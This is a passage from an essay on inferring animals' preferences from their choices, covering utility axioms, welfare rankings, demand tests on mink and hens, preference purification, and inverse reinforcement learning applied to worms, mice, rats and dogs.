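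Losing transitivity is a much bigger problem. No assignment of numbers fits an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. A set of functions doesn't help, because if they all rank A above B and B above C, they all rank A above C too. An observer can still record a number for each *pair* of options, such as how strongly the worms prefer diacetyl to trimethylthiazole, and these numbers may predict choices well. But they measure only an odour's advantage or disadvantage against each of the others, so no odour has a value of its own.

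### Animals that change their minds

The axioms also leave no room for wavering. The commonest way to handle it in machine learning, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that option. The parameter β measures how reliably the chooser follows its utilities. When β is zero, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows, the chooser comes closer to always taking the option with the highest expected utility.

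The jay chose A over B on 60% of trials and B over C on 70%. Its odds were therefore 60 to 40, or 1.5, for A over B, and 70 to 30, or about 2.33, for B over C. Under this formula, the odds of A over C are the product of these two, 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, so the jay should choose A over C on about 78% of trials. If it did so on only 65%, its choices would satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity but not fit the formula.

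An observer can learn more from a jay that wavers than from one that always chooses the same way. If a jay always took A over B and B over C, the observer would learn only the order. With β set at 1, the wavering jay's utilities differ by the logarithm of the odds, about 0.41 between A and B and 0.85 between B and C, so the observer learns without offering any gambles that the second gap is roughly twice the first. But choices determine only the product of β and the utilities. A distracted jay with half the β looks the same as an attentive one that cares half as much about every difference. Yamada's marmosets chose more consistently when they were hungrier. The differences between foods may have mattered more to them, or they may have paid closer attention.

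The formula also implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the worms broke. Random-utility models need not imply it. In these models, the utilities fluctuate and the animal takes whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. In both kinds of model, the utilities determine how often the animal chooses each option, but no longer which one it will choose on a given occasion.

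### A ranking that never overrules a choice

One way to deal with contradictory choices is to keep only the comparisons that the animal never contradicts. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops this idea for economists judging what is good for people whose choices conflict. Under its rule, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a jay, offered foods two at a time, takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, it takes A. It always rejects a fourth food, D, and adding D to a menu doesn't change what it takes.

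The jay never takes B when A is available, so A ranks above B. It never takes C when B is available, because it takes B from a menu of B and C, and A from a menu of all three, so B ranks above C. A, B and C all rank above D. But the jay takes C from a menu of A and C, and A from a menu of A, B and C, so neither A nor C ranks above the other.

The resulting ranking isn't transitive, since A ranks above B and B above C, but A doesn't rank above C. It can't contain a circle, though, as long as the jay takes something from a menu of all three. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the jay couldn't take anything from that menu, because every option would have another ranked above it.

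This argument depends on having seen the jay choose from all three foods at once. From the pairs alone, the rule would put A above B, B above C and C above A. Many experiments on animals offer only pairs, so a reported cycle may partly reflect the menus the experimenters left out. The word "never" causes more trouble, because a few worms will crawl to almost anything. An experimenter might count an option as chosen only if animals take it at least as often as they would by chance, which is half the time from a pair and a third of the time from a menu of three. At least one option on every menu must then count as chosen, so the ranking still can't form a cycle, though the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

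Bernheim and Rangel defend their rule by proving that it never ranks another option on a menu above the one chosen. Other rankings share this property, including the useless one that ranks nothing above anything, but none makes a distinction that the rule misses. The rule can also count more than one option as best. On a menu of A and C, it ranks neither above the other, even though the jay always takes C. Bernheim and Rangel think this is reasonable, and give the example of someone who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but takes nothing when faced with thirty. She might be best off with nothing, or with the strawberry jam she picks when the choice is simple.

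In another of their results, the circumstances of a choice affect which utility function a person follows. If she faces the same menus in each circumstance, their rule ranks x above y exactly when all of those functions do. Suppose a bird prefers seeds to worms when the worms are on the left, prefers worms to seeds when the worms are on the right, and prefers both to bread in either case. The rule would rank seeds and worms above bread but would not rank them against each other. As with the hen, a set of utility functions represents the bird's preferences, but here the set arises from conflicting choices rather than a missing preference.

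The rule requires a decision about which circumstances to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a circumstance would still apply if somebody else made the choice. If a keeper picks the bird's food, the bird's hunger still affects what eating is like for it, so hunger belongs in the description of what the bird gets. They also treat hunger as relevant to a person's welfare. The side the worms are on has no effect on eating them, so an observer can leave it out. Bernheim and Rangel admit that other cases are less clear and that people may draw the line in different places.

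The rule requires no assumption about why the animal chooses as it does. This makes it easy to apply to a bird, but it applies equally well to the toy car that steers towards light. An animal that moved at random among its options would have no ranking, so the rule does at least distinguish such an animal from the jay.

### Nearly having a utility function

Economists also measure how inconsistent choices are. The best-known measure is the efficiency index that Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. We can calculate it for the shopper who spent $8 on fruit each day, when the other day's basket would have cost only $7.

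To find her index, we count the basket she bought as better than another only if the other would have cost less than some fraction of what she spent. When the fraction is 1, each of her baskets counts as better than the other, which is a contradiction. When it falls to 7/8, neither does, because $7 is not less than 7/8 of $8. Afriat's index is the largest fraction at which no contradiction remains, so hers is 7/8, or 0.875. There is then a utility function on which each basket she bought is at least as good as anything she could have had for 87.5% of the money. She chooses like someone with a stable utility function who wastes at most an eighth of her budget. A worm with a limited number of throat contractions could have an index in the same sense, and an index of 0.95 would mean that it wasted at most 5% of them.

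Another measure is the largest share of choices that fit a single ranking. The jay with four foods can face eleven menus of two or more. The ranking A, B, C, D fits its choices from nine of them, and fails only when the menu has A and C but not B. No other ranking fits as many. This measure gives a complete ranking where Bernheim and Rangel's rule gave a partial one, but only by counting the jay's choice of C over A as an error. The jay made that choice every time it faced those menus, and nothing in the score shows that it was an error.

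Either number lets us say that an animal has a utility function to a degree, in the sense that some utility function describes its choices that well. The number doesn't measure how much the animal cares about things, so a jay that scores nine out of eleven may want food just as much as a perfectly consistent one. As in the worms' feeding test, the score also depends on how hard the choices were, so a high score means little until we know what random choices would have scored.

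### What mink and hens will pay

Animal welfare researchers have used weak versions of utility for decades. They test what an animal will work for and how hard it will work, and seldom ask whether its choices satisfy the axioms.

In a consumer-demand test, an animal has to press a lever or push open a heavy door to get a resource, and the experimenter increases the effort required. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains the standard interpretation, which is that demand for necessities falls only a little as the effort rises, while demand for luxuries falls a lot. If doubling the weight of a door cut an animal's visits from 20 a day to 18, its elasticity of demand would be about −0.15. If it cut them to 10, the elasticity would be −1. The closer the elasticity is to zero, the more the resource looks like a necessity.

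Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method to find out what mink in small wire cages were missing. They gave eight male and eight female mink a standard farm cage each, with doors to seven further compartments. Six of these contained, respectively, a pool about 1.5 by 0.5 metres with water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel, a second nest, new objects such as traffic cones, toys to chew, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was left empty to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The experimenters weighted the doors by up to 1.25 kilograms, in 0.25-kilogram steps, and kept each weight for seven days.

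They then compared the compartments on four measures:

- elasticity of demand
- the highest price a mink paid to get in
- the total work it spent on getting in
- consumer surplus, an estimate of how much more it would have been willing to pay than it had to

The pool ranked first on all four measures. The mink worked hard to reach water even though they had lived in farm conditions from birth and breeders had kept mink in captivity for more than seventy generations.

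The experimenters also shut 14 of the mink out of some compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. According to the manuscript of *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, cortisol rose by about 34% when the mink couldn't reach the pool and by 50% when they had no food, but didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript describes the two increases as not significantly different, but the statistic it gives (t = 2.47) would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so there must be an error somewhere. Mink with larger increases in cortisol after losing the pool had also become more active, and cortisol helps to fuel activity, so the rise isn't evidence of distress alone. It is still useful because it points to the same resource as the mink's choices, the pool, without relying on those choices.

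Elasticity was the least dependable of the four measures. *Using economic techniques*, which draws on a four-year study of mink, reports that the measures agreed well overall but that elasticity varied with how much effort a resource already took to reach. This may be because a mink that has to climb two metres to a platform has already made an effort before it meets a weighted door, so doubling the weight doesn't double the total effort. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion, points out that mink also visited less often and stayed longer when a resource became harder to reach. Counting visits alone would make their interest in the pool seem to fall faster than it did.

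An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the animal a fixed amount each time. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, for example, mice always got ten seconds of drinking, however much work it took to get it. But some resources can't usefully be divided into small portions. Olsson and McAdie (2002), in *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens*, note that a perch is valuable to a roosting hen only if she can stay there for as long as she needs to, so it makes little sense to offer it for ten seconds at a time.

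How hard a hen will work for something can also change within the hour. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained 12 hens to push on a locked door to reach a nest box. The door was set to open after 10 newton-seconds of pushing, about the same as pressing with the weight of a kilogram for one second. They tested each hen 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before it laid an egg. They also measured how hard it worked to get back to its home pen, where there was food, after different periods of confinement. Forty minutes before laying, the hens worked about as hard for the nest as they did for the home pen after four hours without food, and twenty minutes before laying they worked harder still. The home pen also held water, litter and a perch, so the hens may not have been working only for food. But hens that had been away longer started feeding sooner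 and fed for longer, which suggests that food was a large part of the reason.

These studies require much weaker assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They involve no gambles, so it doesn't matter whether a mink or a hen satisfies the independence axiom. The animals' choices can vary, provided the averages are stable, and the order of the less important resources can be uncertain. To recommend a pool, we need the mink's demand for it to fall in an orderly way as reaching it takes more effort, and the pool to still rank first when we measure its value differently.

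But these methods don't test transitivity. They score every compartment on the same scale, so they always produce a ranking. If mink offered two resources at a time preferred the pool to the nest, the nest to the toys and the toys to the pool, their scores for the three would still fall into an order. Offering the top few resources in pairs would be a sensible check. For a farmer deciding whether to install a pool, a cycle that included the pool would matter, but a single cycle among the toys, tunnel and traffic cones wouldn't matter much.

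### A rational agent inside the animal

An observer who wants a complete ranking might assume that the jay has one, but that something keeps its choices from reflecting it. Similarly, economists often assume that people who choose inconsistently have consistent preferences underneath, and try to reconstruct what they would choose with full attention, perfect information and more self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

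Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have theories about the shell, such as how attention and hunger affect choices, but nobody has explained how the agent inside is supposed to arrive at consistent preferences.

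Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes but no limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how much health matters compared with enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no mistake in reasoning by following an inclination to take whatever is at the front. So Joe's changing choices don't prove that he has made an error, and he may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for a purifier to find.

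Even when a choice is obviously distorted, we may not be able to tell which option is the mistake. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Workers have a reason to want a bigger snack if they will be hungry when they eat it, but not just because they are hungry when they choose it a week earlier. Still, we can't tell from this whether the worker who picks the apple or the one who picks the Mars bar is mistaken.

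Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what matters more to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that he really prefers fruit. *'On the Econ within'* (2016) answers that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted not being able to buy it. Infante and his co-authors think that anyone who trusts Joe's feelings at the mirror over his feelings in the cafeteria is again assuming an inner agent.

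Other defenders of purification drop the claim that the consistent preferences already exist. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes rationality in how someone reasons from rationality in how her attitudes fit together, and argues that purification needs only the second. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks it most plausible to treat purified preferences as the ones a person *ought* to have, given everything else she wants. This avoids the hidden agent, but Thoma argues that it often gives no answer. She imagines someone choosing a flat who prefers the medium-sized flat to the small one, the large to the medium-sized, and the small to the large, because the flats also differ in distance from work and from nature. If this person ought to be consistent, she ought to change at least one of these preferences, but her other desires may not determine which.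 Until she decides, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her.

If a jay's wants don't settle a comparison, it will probably stay unsettled, because a jay can't think it over and decide as a person can. Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because they allow rankings with gaps, and in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) she defends their approach against Sugden's criticisms. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still maintains that most work of this kind relies on an inner rational agent, though that criticism seems hard to apply to a rule that involves no claims about what lies behind a choice.

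Some corrections are harmless because one option is simply more of what the chooser already wants. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pick the more expensive of two identical energy contracts. We can also safely say that a hungry jay that hasn't learned the odds would prefer the better chance of the same raisins. The jay's choices between A and C are different. It takes C when only those two foods are available, but A when B is also available. If it knows what each food is like, it may have no true preference between A and C, although it still prefers both to D.

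## How does the rationality we assume change the values we infer?

The jay never takes D when another food is available, which suggests that it likes D least, provided that it tends to take what it likes. Behaviour depends both on what an animal wants and on how it turns its wants into actions, and an observer sees only the behaviour. A moth circling a lamp, for example, may want to be near the light. Or it may want to fly level, and keep its back to the brightest thing around because that is usually the sky. It would fly in the same circles either way, but in the first case it would be getting what it wanted and in the second it would be making a mistake.

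Researchers describe what an animal wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how good it is for the animal. The *planner* is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward function from the behaviour, which requires assuming something about the planner.

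### A rat that doesn't wait

Suppose a rat can have one food pellet now or four pellets in nine seconds, and it takes the single pellet on 80% of trials. Under the softmax rule, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice like this one, the odds of taking the single pellet are exp(β × gap). The gap is the utility of one pellet now minus the utility of four pellets later. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so β times the gap must be ln 4, which is about 1.39. To find the gap itself, we have to assume a value for β:

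| Assumed β | Gap | What the rat seems to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | one pellet now |
| 5 | 0.28 | one pellet now, but by less |
| −1 | −1.39 | four pellets later |

As with the attentive and distracted jays, the choice between a β of 1 and a β of 5 matters only when we compare two rats, or the same rat on two days. A negative β matters much more because it describes a planner that usually picks the worse option, so assuming one reverses the preferences we infer for the rat.

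Most people would reject both readings and say that the rat likes four pellets more than one but can't wait. That reading can fit the data too. Suppose β is 1 and one pellet now is worth 2 to the rat. The four delayed pellets must then be worth 2 − 1.39 = 0.61 at the moment of choice. If the planner ignores delay, four pellets are worth 0.61, which is less than one pellet. If a nine-second delay cuts a reward to a tenth of its value, four pellets are worth 6.1, about three times as much as one.

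An experimenter could test this by making the rat wait another 20 seconds for either reward. A rat that ignored delay would still take the single pellet 80% of the time, but a discounting rat might not. Suppose the discounting rat's planner divides each reward by one plus the delay in seconds, which gives the tenth we assumed for nine seconds. One pellet after 20 seconds is then worth 2/21, or 0.10, and four pellets after 29 seconds are worth 6.1/30, or 0.20. The rat should take the single pellet on only about 47% of trials.

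If it did, we could stop saying that the rat prefers one pellet to four. But we still couldn't say whether its impatience is a flaw in its planner or one of its values. Someone could claim that the planner works perfectly and the rat cares about getting food soon. To fit the rat's choices, they would only have to give each amount of food at each delay the number that the discounting planner would have calculated. Both accounts would then predict the same choices in every experiment with food and delays.

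### Any reward function will fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values under some assumption about the agent's rationality. They were writing about people, but the proof applies equally to dogs.

They write π for a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

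p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy, π, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. They prove this in one line, using a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

Suppose a dog goes to its bowl when it is hungry and to its bed when it is tired. At least three odd pairs fit this policy:

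- *(p_g, R_π)*. The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever the dog does and 0 to everything else. The dog is perfectly rational, and all it wants is to do what it does.
- *(−p_g, −R_π)*. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the dog does. The dog hates eating when hungry and resting when tired, and always does what it hates most.
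- *(p_π, 0)*. The planner returns π whatever the reward function is, and every reward is zero. The dog values nothing.

The function R_π is the trick that made the twitching creature a perfect maximiser. More sensible explanations can also be reversed. If a rational planner p with reward function R explains the dog's behaviour, so does an anti-rational planner with −R, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

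These pairs also differ in how rational they take the dog to be. In one, it never makes a mistake, and in another, it makes the worst possible mistake at every step. So behaviour alone can't show how irrational an animal is or what it wants. This is a problem for the coherence objection, because anyone who says that a macaque's choices come from confused values, and not from confusion about how to get what it values, must already have some view of its planner.

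The uncertainty matters to anyone who acts on an animal's behalf. Suppose an owner can't tell whether his dog loves the beach or hates it just as much. If he takes the dog every day or never, he may be making the worst possible mistake. If he takes it every other day, his mistake is exactly half as bad as the worst one, whichever is true. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind from Everitt and colleagues. If an agent's reward function could be anything, then for any choice made on its behalf, there is some reward function under which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

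### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that a dog is anti-rational and has reversed desires seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the dog does is 10,000 characters long. We can turn any planner and reward function that explain the dog's behaviour into such a program by writing them both down and adding an instruction to apply one to the other. If that instruction takes 50 characters, every pair must be at least 9,950 characters long, because a shorter pair would give us a program shorter than 10,000. We can also turn the 10,000-character program into a pair by adding 50 characters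 that set all rewards to zero and make the planner ignore them. According to this pair, the dog values nothing. It is 10,050 characters long, so the pair we had in mind can be at most 100 characters shorter.

"Take the shortest route to the water" is much briefer than a list of every turn a mouse takes from every part of a maze. The shortest program that reproduces the mouse's behaviour might likewise contain a map, a route-finder and the location of the water. We can call the location a reward and the route-finder a planner, or we can call the whole program a planner and say that the mouse wants nothing. The program is almost the same length either way, so attributing a goal to the mouse does little to shorten the description.

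Simplicity is even less help with the reversed pair. Turning p and R into −p and −R adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the intended one, whatever that is.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't favour the intended pair either.

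They also conjecture that the intended pair is usually *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it must also specify when and how far the agent departs from rationality. Their reasons mostly concern people, who have many biases and disagree about what counts as one. The conjecture is less convincing for worms, which may have fewer biases to specify. But the argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

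### What does a worm want at 20°C?

Biologists already infer reward functions from how animals move. *C. elegans* worms that grow up with food at 20°C gather near 20°C on a plate that is warmer at one end, while worms that went without food at that temperature avoid it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tracked worms for an hour on plates with different temperature ranges and tried to infer what the worms were seeking.

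They described a worm's state by the temperature around it and how fast that temperature was changing. Without steering, they assumed, a worm would carry on in roughly the same direction. They also assumed that worms steer optimally, gaining as much reward as they can after subtracting a cost for departing from this passive movement. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is then proportional to

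P(s′|s) × exp(v(s′))

Here P(s′|s) is the probability that the worm drifts from s to s′ without steering, and v(s′) is its expected reward from s′ onward, minus the penalty for steering.

For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. Warming up was desirable in colder places, and cooling down was desirable in warmer ones. For starved worms, 20°C was less desirable than the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change made no difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that they had identified which states are pleasant and unpleasant for the worm. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they measured movement and not pleasure.

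The result also depends on which movements count as passive. The analysis counted only the worm's momentum, but turning towards 20°C might be as automatic for a worm as carrying on in a straight line. If we include that tendency in P, then P already matches the worm's movements. The value v can then be the same everywhere, which makes the reward zero in every state. This gives the pair (p_π, 0) in a model that biologists use.

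Yamaguchi and colleagues checked their model by predicting movements that they had left out when fitting it. It predicted better when it included the rate of temperature change as well as the temperature (p = 0.0002). This is good evidence about what fed worms respond to. But we can't use it to separate the planner from the reward, because every planner-reward pair that produces the same policy makes the same predictions.

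Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature. These worms headed for the cold, and the inferred desirability rose as the temperature fell. Losing the neurons may have made the worms prefer cold, or they may still have wanted 20°C but could no longer find it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that these worms may be unable to tell whether a rise or a fall in temperature is favourable, which fits the second explanation better. But because their method assumes that worms steer optimally, they would infer a change in what the worms find desirable from any such failure.

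### What do thirsty mice want?

Mice can want several things in one night. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used recordings of two groups of ten mice that spent seven hours wandering a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One group was thirsty and had a water port at the end of a branch.

The researchers assumed that mice look ahead, discount later rewards, and choose actions by the softmax rule. They described a mouse's rewards as a mixture of maps, each giving the reward at every place in the maze, and let the mixture change slowly as the mouse grew tired or thirsty. For the thirsty mice, they found one map with high reward at the water port and another with high reward at home. They also found an "explore" map for one of the groups.

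The model has no separate β and treats a mouse's reliability as part of the size of its rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change behaviour. A mouse that enjoys the whole maze, and the port most of all, would therefore behave just like one that dislikes the whole maze but dislikes the port least.

Assuming a different planner would have produced different reward maps. A mouse that could plan only one junction ahead might still reach the port if each junction on the way were slightly more rewarding than the last. The water map would then show a trail of rewards instead of a single peak. If a mouse kept forgetting the layout of the maze, some of its wandering could be a failed search for water or home, so a weaker desire to explore would be enough to explain its behaviour.

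Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, returned to the thirsty mice. They allowed a mouse to switch between reward functions, and allowed rewards to depend on where it had just been. They assumed that the mice acted optimally for whatever they were pursuing at the time, and used a softmax planner with its reliability set in advance. They justified this partly by noting that the mice had learned the best route from the entrance to the water within an hour. That is a fair reason to trust the planner on trips to the water, but a weaker reason to trust it when the mice were exploring.

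The best fit had three reward functions, for water, home and exploring. When a mouse in the exploring mode was at the water port, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying had a reward of 0.4. Ke and colleagues point out that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so it made sense for a mouse to want to leave after drinking.

But a mouse that cared nothing for leaving could do the same thing. If it wanted water and knew there would be none for a while, it would have no reason to stay, and even a slight interest in something else would make it leave. Ke and colleagues' model doesn't track how long ago the mouse drank, so its planner's choices can't depend on whether the port is empty. The model therefore has to represent any effect of the mouse's knowledge as a reward for leaving.

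Simpler versions of the model divided the same journeys differently. Some labelled stretches as "water" even though the mouse never visited the port during them. When Ke and colleagues tried all the versions on simulated animals whose rewards the researchers had set, only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. It also worked with 30% of the data scrambled. But the simulated animals used the same sort of planner that the method assumes, and scrambling adds random errors, whereas a real mouse might make the same mistake every time. The test doesn't measure how far off the inferred rewards would be if mice plan in some other way.

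Even the number of reward functions we infer for an animal depends on the model we use. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), sudden switches between intentions fit animals' behaviour better than gradual change. But if a model that switches between three reward functions fits a mouse's behaviour well, we can't conclude that the mouse lacks a single set of values. The three functions can also be written as one if the description of the mouse's state includes thirst.

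The rewards we infer also depend on how much we assume the animal cares about the future. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) fits weights that describe an animal's recurring patterns of movement, then turns them into rewards by subtracting the future value that each movement leads to, multiplied by a discount factor γ. If γ is zero, meaning the animal cares only about the present, the weights are themselves the rewards. A higher γ gives different rewards from the same movements.

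### Charity towards a dog

Philosophers had worked on a similar problem for decades. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. Whether she agrees with a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, but the interpreter can observe only that she agrees. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that she is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was unavoidable because if someone's beliefs seemed mostly absurd, we would have no reason to think we had found her beliefs at all.

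Davidson did not extend this charity to dogs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses Malcolm's dog, which barks up an oak when the cat is in the maple. He asks whether a dog that believes the cat went up the oak also believes that it went up the oldest tree in sight. He thinks that a belief about a tree requires a network of related beliefs, and that a dog's behaviour gives us no good reason to attribute these to it. He also argues that having beliefs requires understanding that they could be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. On his view, desires are part of the same network, so a dog has no desires in the full sense either. But he accepts that talking as if it had desires may be the best way to explain its behaviour.

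His question about the oak shows that we can't say exactly how a dog sees its quarry. It might be chasing that particular cat, or prey, or anything small that runs. This is a reason to describe the dog's desire loosely, but it doesn't show that the dog has no desire. The claim about the concept of belief is harder to accept. If the dog hears the cat in the maple and runs there, it has corrected its mistake, whether or not it can think of it as a mistake.

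In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Several of his principles for answering this concern language, but two could apply to a dog. Under the principle of rationalization, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Under Lewis's principle of charity, they should be roughly the ones we think he ought to have, given the life he has had.

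Rationalization rules out the dog that values nothing and the dog that always does what it hates, since neither has a good reason to walk to its bowl. Lewis later gave a reason to reject R_π as well. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he says that interpreters should prefer natural desires, such as a desire for long life, to contrived ones, such as a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday. R_π attributes a desire to do whatever one in fact does, which is very contrived.

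Lewis's two principles work less well for the rat that took the single pellet, because we have to choose between them. We could be charitable about its reasoning and say that it plans perfectly but puts great value on getting food soon. Or we could be charitable about its desires and say that it wants more food, as any hungry animal should, but plans badly. It is also unclear what a dog ought to want. Most people would not want to roll on a dead fish, but when a dog does it at every opportunity we conclude that it likes the smell.

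Daniel Dennett bases what an animal ought to want on its needs. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), he holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew that it would stay there.

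On Dennett's view, many animals have desires. But we can't select a planner and a reward function by how well they predict behaviour, since all the pairs that fit the behaviour predict it equally well. Dennett chooses among them by assuming that the animal is rational. He also accepts that two interpretations can sometimes work equally well, and thinks that there is then no deeper fact about which is correct.

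An anti-rational dog with reversed desires may just be an ordinary dog described in a confusing notation. If reward is only whatever a planner steers towards, the two descriptions differ no more than if we had swapped the names of positive and negative charge. But if reward means pleasure, the two dogs are different, because one enjoys its dinner and the other suffers while eating it. Natural selection on behaviour wouldn't help us choose between them, since they eat the same food and leave the same number of puppies.

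### Looking at how the choice is made

If behaviour is not enough, we could look at the process behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who has a strong hand and calls. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as though his hand were even stronger. Alice may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win.

Suppose we could see the algorithm she is following. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when that chance is above half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner, and calls when that chance is *below* half, she seems to want Bob to win. Both algorithms lead her to call this time, but they suggest opposite desires.

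This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm stand for. In a program we might trust a label such as "chance of winning", but the parts of a brain have no labels. We do know that a worm's AFD neurons respond to changes in temperature, so it is reasonable to suspect that a worm without them has lost information rather than come to prefer the cold. We would need a different kind of evidence to know which neural signals express the worm's goals rather than what it senses.

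### Using one value to infer another

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests that we can infer some values from others. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who inferred that she finds being vaccinated rewarding would have misunderstood her, because she wants the vaccination only as a way of avoiding flu. On his account, the value of an outcome is whatever reward it has in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things that she values.

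Suppose food is worth 10 to a worm and 20°C is worth nothing in itself. If a fed worm has learned to expect food 60% of the time at 20°C and 10% of the time elsewhere, being at 20°C is worth 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.1 = 5 more to it than being elsewhere. If a starved worm expects food 10% of the time at 20°C and 30% elsewhere, being at 20°C is worth 2 less to it than being elsewhere. We can then say that both worms want food but have learned different things about where to find it, rather than that they have opposite tastes in temperature. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly suggest that fed worms head for 20°C because they associate it with food, though they did not test this.

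But the links between values don't determine which values are positive and which are negative. If food is worth −10, then 20°C is worth −5 to the fed worm and 2 to the starved one, and both worms would behave as before if they had an anti-rational planner. The method also assumes that an animal values means according to what it expects them to achieve. De Font-Reaulx defends this assumption for people, but a worm might have acquired a tendency to head for 20°C without expecting anything.

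### Which assumptions can we defend?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an example of one that people hardly notice making: if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry, and that is not a good thing.

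Assumptions like this are riskier with other species. A chimpanzee that seems to be grinning is often frightened. It seems better to start with assumptions we would find hard to give up for any animal. One is that a hungry animal wants food. Another is that animals get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, at least in simple, familiar situations. A third is that an animal doesn't switch to a completely different planner whenever the experimenter changes one detail.

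Suppose we offer the rat one pellet or four, both immediately, and it nearly always takes the four. Since it is hungry and the choice is easy, these assumptions let us conclude that it values four pellets more than one. When it later takes one pellet now over four in nine seconds, we can attribute the change to the delay. A sceptic who insisted that the rat hates food and chooses what it likes least would have no grounds for any claim about what the rat wants, including the claim that its wants are inconsistent.

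An observer can also try several planners that respect these assumptions and see which conclusions they share. We infer that the thirsty mice want water whether we assume they plan one junction ahead or ten, and whether or not we assume they know that the port takes 90 seconds to refill. We can't tell whether they also want to get away from the port after drinking, because a planner that knows about the refill would leave without any such desire. The rat wants four pellets more than one, but we can't say how much more until we decide whether its impatience is one of its values.

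## Can values be defined by what happens inside the animal?

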